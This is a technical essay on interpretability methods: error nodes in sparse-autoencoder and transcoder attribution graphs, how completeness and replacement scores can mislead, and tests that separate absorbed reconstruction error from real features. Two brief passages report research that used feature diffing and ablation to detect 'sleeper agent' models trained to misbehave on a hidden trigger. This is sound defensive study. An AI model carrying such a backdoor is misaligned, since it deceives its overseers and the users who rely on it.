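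Most outputs of a language model are not linear in its activations, so researchers replace $w$ with the gradient, the slope of the output at the current activation. The gradient can be misleading. Suppose an output rises one-for-one with a feature's strength until the strength reaches 1, then stays flat. At strength 3 the slope is zero, so the feature gets no credit, although removing it would lower the output by 1. Integrated gradients, a slower method, averages the slope from 0 to 3. The average is 1/3, and multiplying it by 3 gives the correct credit of 1.

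### Error terms in sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, traced circuits in this way through SAEs for Pythia-70M. Their main test was whether a verb agrees with its subject. For the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", the metric $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The effect of a node with activation $a$ is

$$\text{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}),$$

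which is the change in the metric when the node takes its value from the other prompt. Measuring this for every node would take too long, so they estimated it by multiplying the gradient by the change in activation. The simple gradient was accurate except in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where it underestimated the effects, so they used integrated gradients.

The SAE errors made up 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the activations. Marks and colleagues treated each error vector as a separate node, estimated its effect as they did for features, and kept it in the circuit if the effect was large enough.

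To score a circuit, they fixed every node outside it at its average value. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than a model with every node fixed. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance. For one of the harder sentence types, they used a stricter threshold to keep the number of nodes small enough to label by hand. That circuit had 86 nodes but a faithfulness of only 0.21.

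### Error nodes in attribution graphs

The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues use transcoders, usually cross-layer ones, and describe a single prompt. Their nodes are the active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the likely next tokens and the errors. The method freezes the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values on that prompt. The transcoders replace the MLPs, so each feature's input becomes a linear function of the earlier nodes. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is again activation times effect,

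$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from the source's decoder to the target's encoder. A feature's incoming edges sum exactly to its value before the activation threshold.

An error node holds the difference between an MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction at one layer and token. Adding these differences back makes the graph reproduce the model's activations and output exactly. This would be true with any transcoder, even one that always returned zero, because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoder misses. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the match holds only on the given input, since the errors are specific to it.

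Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. A researcher who traces an answer back to an error node cannot go any further.

### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both start from the absolute values of the edge weights, rescaled so that each node's input weights sum to 1. A node's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths from it to the output, where a path's strength is the product of its rescaled edge weights.

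The completeness score looks at each node's immediate inputs. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines it as the fraction of those inputs that comes from features or embeddings rather than errors, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the fraction of influence that travels from the embeddings to the output entirely through features. Every path traced backward ends at either an embedding or an error node, so

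$$\text{replacement} = \frac{\text{influence of embeddings}}{\text{influence of embeddings} + \text{influence of errors}} .$$

Suppose an answer depends on one feature, which depends on a second, which depends on an embedding. If each of the three steps gets 80 percent of its input from the previous one and 20 percent from an error, completeness is 0.8, but replacement is $0.8^3$, or 0.51. (Marks and colleagues use "completeness" for something else, the performance that remains after removing the circuit, for which the ideal is 0.)

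On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. Almost all of the gain is in replacement, and path length can explain it. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If every step retained a share equal to the completeness score, the replacement scores for paths of those lengths would be about $0.80^{2.3} = 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} = 0.40$. The replacement score therefore also rises when a cross-layer transcoder skips steps that the model takes.

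*CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports higher scores of about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The same transcoders explained only 70 to 80 percent of the variance. The scores can be higher than the explained variance because an error lowers them only if it lies along a direction that affects some node in the graph.

Scores from different graphs are hard to compare. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* found that both scores rose with the length of a conversation but did not establish why. Pruning also affects the scores, because Ameisen and colleagues count pruned nodes as errors. When they pruned the graph for one acronym from 236 nodes to 55, completeness fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and at 27 nodes it was 0.58. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the website Neuronpedia applies a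 stricter rule to hand-built subgraphs and counts only the features that a user has grouped.

One decomposition can score better than another while fitting the model less well. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B. The paper's own design, which shares one limit on active features among all layers, explained the most variance on new data and had the highest scores. But the JumpReLU version came second on replacement even though it left the most variance unexplained, 32 percent against 27 to 29 percent for the others. It used 452 active features per token, compared with 360 or fewer for the others, which creates more paths.

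Because the score uses absolute values, the features' share of a node's input can rise even when their total and the error stay the same. Suppose features add 1 to the input and an error adds another 1, so the features' share is half. With a different dictionary, one feature might add 5 and another subtract 4. The features still add 1 in total and the error is still 1, but the features' share is now 9 out of 10. A feature that cancels another feature's mistake improves the score in this way.

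A graph can get a perfect replacement score without making the model easier to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that a graph built from all of a model's own MLP neurons scores 1, because the neurons leave no error.

### A complete graph with the wrong credit

In the three-atom example from matching pursuit, the stagewise code for the signal $x = d_1 + d_2 = (1, 1, 0)$ had coefficients of 0.28 on each true atom and 1.2 on the overlapping atom $d_3 = (0.6, 0.6, 0.529)$. Its residual was $(0, 0, -0.635)$.

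The output $w = (1, 1, 0)$ depends only on the first two coordinates. Its true value is 2, with 1 from each true atom. The graph instead credits $d_3$ with $1.2 \times (0.6 + 0.6) = 1.44$ and the two true atoms with 0.28 each. The error node gets 0 because the whole error lies in the third coordinate, which does not affect this output.

An atom that is not in the signal receives 72 percent of the credit. The graph still looks complete because all of the credit goes to named features.

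An output that reads only the third coordinate, $w = (0, 0, 1)$, exposes the mistake. Its true value is 0, but in the graph $d_3$ contributes +0.635 and the error node contributes −0.635. Half of the input, in absolute value, now comes from error, and the cancellation suggests a problem with $d_3$ that the first output does not reveal.

### Giving the error a name

A second dictionary trained on the error learns the atom $(0, 0, -1)$ and activates it at 0.635, which makes the reconstruction exact. The table compares the resulting credits with those from a joint fit of the original three atoms.

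| Output reads | Code | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | $d_3$ | Second-stage atom | Error node | Share from features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | Stagewise | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1.44 | – | 0 | 100% |
| (1, 1, 0) | With second dictionary | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1.44 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| (1, 1, 0) | Joint fit | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 | 100% |
| (0, 0, 1) | Stagewise | 0 | 0 | 0.635 | – | −0.635 | 50% |
| (0, 0, 1) | With second dictionary | 0 | 0 | 0.635 | −0.635 | 0 | 100% |
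| (0, 0, 1) | Joint fit | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | No input |

The second dictionary changes nothing for the first output, so $d_3$ keeps its false credit. For the second output, it moves −0.635 from an error node to a named feature. This raises the features' share from 50 to 100 percent and removes the only sign that $d_3$ was wrong. If the new atom fires on recognizable inputs, someone may give it a sensible label and describe it as a feature that suppresses this output.

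The higher share would be justified if the network really represented four features here: $d_3$ at 1.2, $d_1$ and $d_2$ at 0.28 each, and a fourth that the first dictionary missed. That combination produces the same activation, $(1, 1, 0)$, and the same graph, so the scores rise by the same amount whether the second dictionary captures a missed feature or a correction to the first dictionary's error.

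Marks and colleagues noticed that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits built with better SAEs, and they suggested using that share to measure SAE quality. This could work for SAEs trained once on the full activation. It would be a poor measure for a series of SAEs trained on residuals, because each new stage is trained to shrink the error.

### Removing the error nodes

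Marks and colleagues also tested their circuits without the error nodes. Removing the errors of the residual-stream SAEs severely disrupted the model and limited the performance any circuit could reach. Removing the errors in the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. This is expected, because the residual stream contains the outputs of all earlier layers.

In attribution graphs, removing every error node leaves the plain replacement model, whose top prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts.

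These results show that the models' behavior depends on the contents of the error nodes, but not that those contents are structure the decomposition missed. In the three-atom example, deleting the error changes the activation from $(1, 1, 0)$ to $(1, 1, 0.635)$. A later layer that reads the third coordinate would then receive a false signal, even though the error contained only the correction for $d_3$'s mistake.

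Marks and colleagues eliminated the model's performance on the task by removing a few features while leaving every error in place, so the errors alone were not enough to perform it.

The size of such effects depends on the method of removal. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reexamined a well-known circuit and found that its faithfulness was substantially higher when edges were removed instead of nodes, and that it rose with the number of prompts used to compute the averages. The "severely disrupted" result therefore applies to replacing errors with their averages, and another kind of replacement might do more or less damage.

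Another approach is to choose parts that leave no error. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through the neurons inside each MLP, whose contributions add up exactly to its output. They also multiplied activations by gradients, which they computed in a linearized version of the model, but they tested the circuits in the original model. On the same kinds of verb-agreement sentences, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly perfect faithfulness.

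Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half the performance. Arora and colleagues attribute the earlier poor results for neurons largely to the choice of coordinates. They made their circuits about 100 times smaller by using the activations inside the MLP instead of the coordinates of its output.

A decomposition without an error term can still be hard to interpret, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. When Llama answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the automatic search returned 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's strength altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. The other 234 neurons also had high attribution scores, but the simplified account leaves them out.

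### Ablating a feature in the original model

A natural way to check a feature's credit is to set the feature to zero and observe the effect. Doing this inside the graph's own model mostly tests the transcoders, because that model keeps the error nodes fixed at values computed for the unmodified prompt and uses the transcoders to compute how later features respond. The real MLPs may respond differently.

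Ameisen and colleagues measured the difference by making the same change in both models. One layer later, the resulting activation changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The gap grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the changes.

To repeat the ablation in the original model, we subtract the feature's contribution from the real MLP output and run the later layers. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues compared a feature's influence on later features in the graph with the effect of ablating that feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are useful for predicting the effects of interventions.

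However, some of this agreement is built in. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that experiments are almost bound to confirm a direct edge when attention is frozen, because both the edge and the experiment measure the same linear effect of a decoder on an encoder. In the three-atom example, subtracting $1.2\,d_3$ from the real activation leaves $(0.28, 0.28, -0.635)$. The original model's first output falls from 2 to 0.56, and this drop of exactly 1.44 matches the credit given to $d_3$, even though $d_3$ was not in the signal.

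Indirect effects are a better test than direct ones. If feature A excites B and B excites C, ablating A will reduce B almost automatically, but whether C also falls depends on the model's own computation. Ablating $d_3$ also pushes the third coordinate from 0 to −0.635, and a real MLP might respond to that change in a way no transcoder feature predicts.

Hanna and Ameisen tested indirect effects in Qwen-3 models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model answers "an", and its graph contains features for "accountant", the word that would come next. Ablating such features made the correct article less likely, mainly when it was "an". When a model had failed, multiplying the features by five made "an" more likely, while multiplying random features did not. The effects became much weaker when they froze all the other features so that only direct effects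 remained. The "accountant" features therefore work partly through later features, and the arithmetic of direct edges does not guarantee such indirect effects.

This is good evidence that the directions influence the choice of article, but weaker evidence about how to divide the credit among overlapping features. If a later feature fires only when both $d_1$ and $d_2$ are present, ablating $d_3$ would also switch it off, because $d_3$ holds 72 percent of each.

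Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, instead of zero, to change an answer meaningfully. They suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism, which is plausible. But setting a feature to a negative multiple shows less about what it contributed on the original prompt than setting it to zero does.

### The case for error nodes

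The best argument for error nodes is that they show how much of the model's behavior the features leave unexplained. Marks and colleagues describe them as part of a principled decomposition into potentially interpretable features and whatever the SAEs have not yet captured. If a method dropped the errors and rescaled the features to make up the total, a graph built with a poor dictionary would look as informative as one built with a good one.

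In one example, Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware, using scrambled spelling and capitalization, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal, although a reader could see that the explanation was missing. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) warn in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building these graphs, that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its influence comes from error nodes.

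An attribution graph can have a low share of error and still leave a large gap in the explanation, because error nodes record only what the transcoders failed to reconstruct. The graphs take attention patterns as given, so a failure to explain why the model attended to a word does not count as error. When Ameisen and colleagues studied a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not explain how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even when the model gave an answer because one of them was suppressed.

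Researchers could add a second dictionary without losing the information that error nodes provide. They could report both scores twice, once counting the second-stage features as features and once counting them as errors, the way Ameisen and colleagues already count pruned nodes. In the three-atom example, the second output's share would be 100 percent under the first count and 50 percent under the second. The difference would show how much of the explanation depends on features trained to fit the first dictionary's error.

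## Tests that separate absorbed error from structure

Counting second-stage features separately shows how much of an explanation depends on them, but not whether they represent anything in the network. We can test this by changing something that a correction depends on and checking whether the feature remains, or by comparing the feature with ones that had no chance to learn anything. Researchers developed most of these methods on ordinary SAEs, but six tests also work for features trained on a residual, which we call late features.

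The "dog but not labrador" atom is a good test case because we know it only removes the excess that the tilted dog atom, $(0.957, 0.290)$, adds to plain dogs. The second-stage labrador atom, $(-0.290, 0.957)$, mixes a correction with real structure, so a good test should give different results for the two atoms.

### Refitting all the stages together

The most direct test unfreezes every stage and continues training them jointly on the full activation, with the sparsity penalty still in place. Each feature keeps its position in the dictionary, so we can compare it with its earlier self. Let $z_i$ and $d_i$ be a late feature's activation and direction before the refit, and $z_i'$ and $d_i'$ the same quantities afterwards. One measure of change is the rotation, $\cos(d_i, d_i')$. The other is the retained contribution, summed over test inputs:

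$$R_i = \frac{\sum_n \langle z_i d_i,\; z_i' d_i' \rangle}{\sum_n \|z_i d_i\|^2} .$$

$R_i$ is 1 if the feature's contribution is unchanged and 0 if the feature stops firing. As the first stage improves, $R_i$ should fall toward 0 if the feature corrects first-stage error, and stay near 1 or rise if it captures distinct structure.

Suppose the refit of the dog dictionary uses gradient descent to lower total activation while keeping the reconstruction exact, as a weak penalty would. The dog atom then turns back 17 degrees to $(1, 0)$, and the "dog but not labrador" atom stops firing, so its $R$ is 0. The "dog but not labrador" atom turns only about 5 degrees, because it gets no more updates once it stops firing. The labrador atom has an $R$ of 1 but turns 62 degrees, to $(0.707, 0.707)$, because feature absorption lowers the penalty. Anyone who measured only rotation would keep the "dog but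 not labrador" atom and reject the labrador atom.

The choice of objective for the refit can also mislead. Refitting on squared error alone changes nothing here, so the correction gets a perfect score. If the refit still shrinks the first stage's activations, the corrections for that shrinkage remain. In a series of TopK SAEs, each stage has its own quota of active features. Pooling the quotas makes features compete across stages, and some may disappear for that reason alone.

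Features also rotate for reasons unrelated to error absorption. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, an informal note from Anthropic, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned an SAE with 256,000 features to study "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. They introduced the new model and the new data in both orders and looked for features that rotated strongly in the second step of each. They found 169. A language model judged 12 percent of these relevant to the hidden behavior, compared with 4 percent of randomly chosen features.

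But when Bricken and colleagues repeated the experiment with an ordinary model in place of the sleeper agent, 17 percent of the strongly rotated features still looked relevant, because the new data alone had rotated them. They conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives. A refit of a stagewise dictionary therefore needs a control, such as an ordinary SAE trained for the same number of additional tokens.

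### Changing the first stage

A correction depends on a particular first stage, so it may disappear when that stage changes. The test retrains the first stage with a new random seed, a different number of atoms or a different place in the sequence, then trains a new late stage on each new residual. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, use a suitable measure for ordinary SAEs, the share of $N$ other runs that contain a similar atom:

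$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A late feature with a low score may be a correction to one run's quirks. A high score rules that out, but not a correction to an error that every run makes.

Studies of ordinary SAEs show how much recurrence to expect. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) reported that their results were robust across two seeds in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired each feature with exactly one partner in the other SAE and counted it as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched that partner's.

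By this rule, two TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 features, shared 42 percent of them, compared with 30 percent for the wider SAEs on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine seeds, about 35 percent of a run's features appeared in no other run. Agreement rose with longer training and fell with wider dictionaries or more active features. SAEs with a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, which helps explain the earlier result.

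Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random starting weights. About 52 percent of features recurred in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent recurred in at most 5 percent. Training on ten times as much data still left about 8 percent in the second group. (Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar split in TopK transcoders, where the features that recurred were mostly copies of neurons.)

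A feature that fails to recur can still be part of a real structure. Together, the unstable features of one run spanned nearly the same subspace as those of another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in one plane. The SAEs found the plane each time, but a typical feature in it recurred in only about a quarter of runs, while features outside it nearly always recurred. Similarly, the atoms along a circle are meaningful as a set, but not in their individual positions. It is therefore worth comparing both the late features and the subspaces they span.

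For the dog example, the result depends on what we change:

- **Seed.** The best single atom has the same tilt in every run, so "dog but not labrador" always returns and scores 1.
- **Size.** With two atoms, the first stage can represent every dog exactly and leaves no residual. The correction disappears, as it should. But if the new dictionary has feature absorption, its labrador atom has a cosine similarity of only 0.47 with the old one, so the real feature also seems to disappear.
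- **Order.** Running the two finished stages in reverse changes nothing, because the second-stage atoms are orthogonal to the tilted one.

### Comparing with noise and random networks

A late stage can reduce error even on data with no meaningful structure. We can measure this effect by training an identical late stage on Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real residual, then comparing the two stages' explained variance and interpretability scores. If the scores are similar, we have no evidence that the real late stage found anything beyond the covariance. If the real late stage scores much higher, the residual has further structure, but the first stage may have either missed that structure or created it.

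In the dog example, the residuals and the matching noise all lie on one line. Because activations cannot be negative, the stage trained on noise learns the same two opposite atoms as the stage trained on the real residuals, so the atoms' directions are not evidence of structure. Their interpretability scores differ because the noise-trained atoms fire at random, while the "dog but not labrador" atom fires on exactly the plain dogs. That atom scores well above the noise baseline because it corrects a systematic error.

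Noise is also a weak baseline, because text has structure of its own. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. As a further control, they gave the trained models a new random vector for every token, which removed any consistent link between the text and the activations.

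A language model then described a sample of 100 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to predict which tokens activated them. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The trained and random scores differed more for small models. One explanation is that a random network preserves much of the sparse structure of its input, so an SAE can still learn features that fire on particular words. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may still learn more from trained models. Features in later layers of the trained models fired on a wider variety of tokens, while those in the random models still fired on only one or a few.

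A better baseline for late features would therefore run the whole two-stage procedure on a randomly initialized network and measure how often features recur as well as how interpretable they are. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, the feature descriptions still scored well, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

Another baseline keeps the real activations and restricts the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with the decoder or the encoder fixed at random values. In a softer version, they let the decoder directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

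| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder near random start | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU, 160 active features) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Single-feature concept detection (BatchTopK, 225 active) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL editing score (BatchTopK, 160 or more active) | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 (at 160 active) |

The softer version also scored nearly as high on interpretability as the fully trained SAE (0.88 against 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on the standard measures do not prove that an SAE has learned meaningful features. In concept detection, a dictionary of 73,728 random directions did as well as a trained one.

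The softer baseline is only partly random, however, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets each direction rotate by up to 37 degrees. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given target has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.1, and rotating it 37 degrees toward the target raises this to about two-thirds. The strictly random versions did clearly worse on explained variance and editing, so those measures do respond to learning. The same comparison for a late stage would draw random atoms with the residual's covariance, keep them fixed, and train only the encoder.

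### Latent scaling

The next test needs no new training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* to check claims that a feature exists in only one of two models. They studied crosscoders, which are SAEs that reconstruct the activations of two models from one shared set of feature activations. Each feature has a separate direction for each model. If a feature's direction for the base model shrinks to zero, the feature seems to belong only to the chat model, which was trained to hold conversations.

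Latent scaling checks this by finding the multiple of a feature that best fits some target $y$. If $f_n$ is the feature's activation on input $n$ and $d$ is its direction (for the chat model, in this case), then

$$\beta(y) = \arg\min_\beta \sum_n \|\beta f_n d - y_n\|^2 = \frac{\sum_n f_n \langle d, y_n\rangle}{\|d\|^2 \sum_n f_n^2} .$$

The ratio $\nu = \beta(h^{\text{base}})/\beta(h^{\text{chat}})$ compares the fit to the two models' activations. It should be near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for a shared one. Replacing the activations with the crosscoder's errors gives a ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$, and using its reconstructions gives $\nu^{r}$. The reconstruction used to compute the errors omits the feature's own contribution. A high $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ indicates that the sparsity penalty removed a direction the base model needed. A high $\nu^{r}$ indicates that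 other features already represent the same content in the base model.

On Gemma 2 2B, a crosscoder with an ordinary sparsity penalty produced 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the chat model. Of these, 2,132 (67 percent) failed the test because their ratio was above 0.6. Across five pairs of models, the failure rate ranged from 49.5 to 98.3 percent. With a BatchTopK crosscoder, only 1 of 134 features failed on Gemma, and the failure rate was at most 13.4 percent on any pair. So most of the apparent differences between the models came from the penalty.

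To use the method on a late feature, we can compare its fit to the full activation $x$, the first stage's reconstruction $\hat x$ and the residual $r = x - \hat x$. The three results satisfy

$$\beta(x) = \beta(\hat x) + \beta(r) .$$

The contributions of other late features active on the same inputs should count as part of $\hat x$. A late feature that fits its residual well has $\beta(r)$ near 1, and the other two values show what it adds to. The table gives four cases, including the second-dictionary atom that corrected $d_3$ in the three-atom example.

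| Late feature | $\beta(r)$ | $\beta(\hat x)$ | $\beta(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing feature orthogonal to the first stage | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Restores 20 percent lost to shrinkage | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Corrects the false atom $d_3$ | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| "Dog but not labrador" | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A value of $\beta(x)$ well above 1 suggests the late feature is adding more of something the first stage already represents. A value near 0 means the feature's direction is absent from the activation, so the feature is only removing something the first stage added. The test flags the correction to $d_3$ even though that correction improved the attribution graph's scores.

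The test misses "dog but not labrador" completely because the best-fitting tilted atom leaves a residual orthogonal to itself, which makes the correction indistinguishable from a missing feature. Overlapping directions can also shift the values for genuine features, which is why Minder and colleagues calibrated their ratios on features known to be shared. Testing a late stage requires a similar reference group.

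### Intervening in the original network

An intervention tests whether the network uses a late feature. The basic version subtracts the feature's contribution, $z_i d_i$, from the real activation on inputs where the feature fires, runs the remaining layers of the original model, and measures how much the output probabilities change. A second version adds the feature's direction, $d_i$, on inputs where the feature is inactive. Both effects need to be compared with the effects of changes of the same size along directions in which activations naturally vary.

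If neither change has an effect, the network probably does not use the feature on those inputs. If both have the effects the feature's description predicts, the case for distinct structure is much stronger. An effect from removal alone is suspicious, because a "dog but not labrador" feature behaves this way.

How well a test identifies the important features also depends on how the crosscoder was trained. Minder and colleagues added groups of chat features to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how much closer the output came to the real chat model's. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the features ranked most specific to the chat model closed 50 percent of the gap in the first few tokens of a response, and the other half closed 6 percent. With the penalty-trained crosscoder, latent scaling identified the important features, but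 the size of a feature's base-model direction did not.

Applied to a late stage, this design would start from the first stage's reconstruction and add late features to it. A feature that only corrects the first stage's error would then pass the test, because it moves the reconstruction closer to the real activation. Subtracting the feature from the real activation avoids that problem.

A successful edit does not prove that a direction is the right one. In the RAVEL results above, where the experimenters trained a selection of features to transfer between two inputs, directions kept near random starting points worked as well as trained ones. A real feature can also seem unimportant when others carry the same information. Bricken and colleagues could not stop the sleeper agent's behavior by setting one relevant feature to zero, but succeeded when they zeroed between 10 and 200 similar features.

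### Testing on different data

The last test changes the data. The simplest version runs the decomposition, with every stage frozen, on a different kind of text and measures how much of the first stage's error each late feature removes when it fires. A feature that reduces error on its training text but increases it elsewhere has probably learned something specific to the first stage's mistakes on the training text.

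But even good features may do worse on unfamiliar text, as the violations Dorrell found outside the training data suggest. A late feature's decline is therefore informative only when compared with the decline of first-stage features on the same text.

The frozen version also cannot expose the dog correction, because the tilted atom produces the same error on every plain dog and the second stage corrects it perfectly, whatever the mix of breeds. A more revealing version retrains both stages on data with a different share $p$ of labradors. The tilt $\theta$ of the first atom then satisfies $\tan 2\theta = 2p/(1-p)$, and the second-stage atoms respond as follows.

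| Share of dogs that are labradors | Tilt of the dog atom | "Dog but not labrador" on plain dogs | Labrador atom on labradors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3° | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 25% | 17° | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 32° | 0.53 | 0.32 |

A plain dog is the same vector in every row, but the strength of the correction changes tenfold because it depends on the tilt. As labradors become rarer, the correction shrinks toward 0 and the labrador atom approaches its full strength of 1. With real SAEs, it is hard to know which concept to vary. A label such as "dog but not labrador" can help by naming the concept that may have caused the tilt.

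### Why one test is not enough

"Dog but not labrador" gets a perfect score on the seed test, and features in real SAEs can also recur consistently despite systematic error. Among the designs that Gerasimov and colleagues compared, the most stable was the SAE with an ordinary sparsity penalty. That penalty introduces a systematic error by shrinking activations, yet fewer than 1 percent of the SAE's features were unstable, compared with 5 to 12 percent for TopK SAEs.

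Rare features have the opposite problem, because training can miss them even when they are real. On artificial data with realistic frequencies, the best design that Korznikov and colleagues tested recovered only 43 percent of the true features, and nearly all of those were common. If a training run finds a particular rare feature one time in five, four further runs will all miss it 41 percent of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features fired on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for the stable ones.

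Some features that do not recur still have clear meanings. Paulo and Belrose describe one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Rejecting every such feature would discard real structure, although a clear description does not prove that a feature is real.

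Refitting can help in both cases. It removes the dog correction even though that correction recurs perfectly, and it should preserve a useful rare feature because training starts from a dictionary that already contains it. If the refit repeats the first stage's shrinkage, latent scaling can detect what refitting misses. All of these checks can miss feature absorption, as in the "short" feature.

### The order in which to run them

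The tests that need no training are a sensible place to start. The table lists all six tests by roughly how much work they take, and shows what researchers have done so far with SAEs trained on residuals.

| Test | Work required | Use on residual-trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Latent scaling | One pass over the activations | Apparently none |
| Different data, all stages frozen | One pass over new text | Partial: Koriagin and colleagues measured the whole second stage on general text |
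| Intervention | Several runs of the network for each feature | Partial: Gadgil and colleagues edited small groups of features but did not separate the stages |
| Noise or random baseline | At least one extra late stage, plus scoring | Apparently none |
| Joint refit | One long training run, plus a control | Apparently none; Koriagin and colleagues fine-tuned only the first stage |
| New first stages | A whole new series for each change | Partial: Gadgil and colleagues averaged stability over all eight stages |

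The joint refit follows most directly from the definition of error absorption, but apparently nobody has run it on these SAEs. The stability test is closer to completion. Gadgil and colleagues already have ensembles trained from different seeds, so reporting stability separately for each stage would require no new training.

Latent scaling can come first because it needs only a sample of activations (Minder and colleagues used 50 million tokens) and quickly finds late features that restore shrunken activations or remove false ones. Researchers can then use interventions and frozen tests on new text mainly for the features that matter to a claim. A noise baseline is worth running before anyone cites interpretability scores as evidence.

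Any late feature that someone wants to name as a cause should then go through a joint refit. Retraining with new first stages comes last because it takes so much computing time. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 to train each SAE, so five runs of an eight-stage series would take about 480 hours at that rate.
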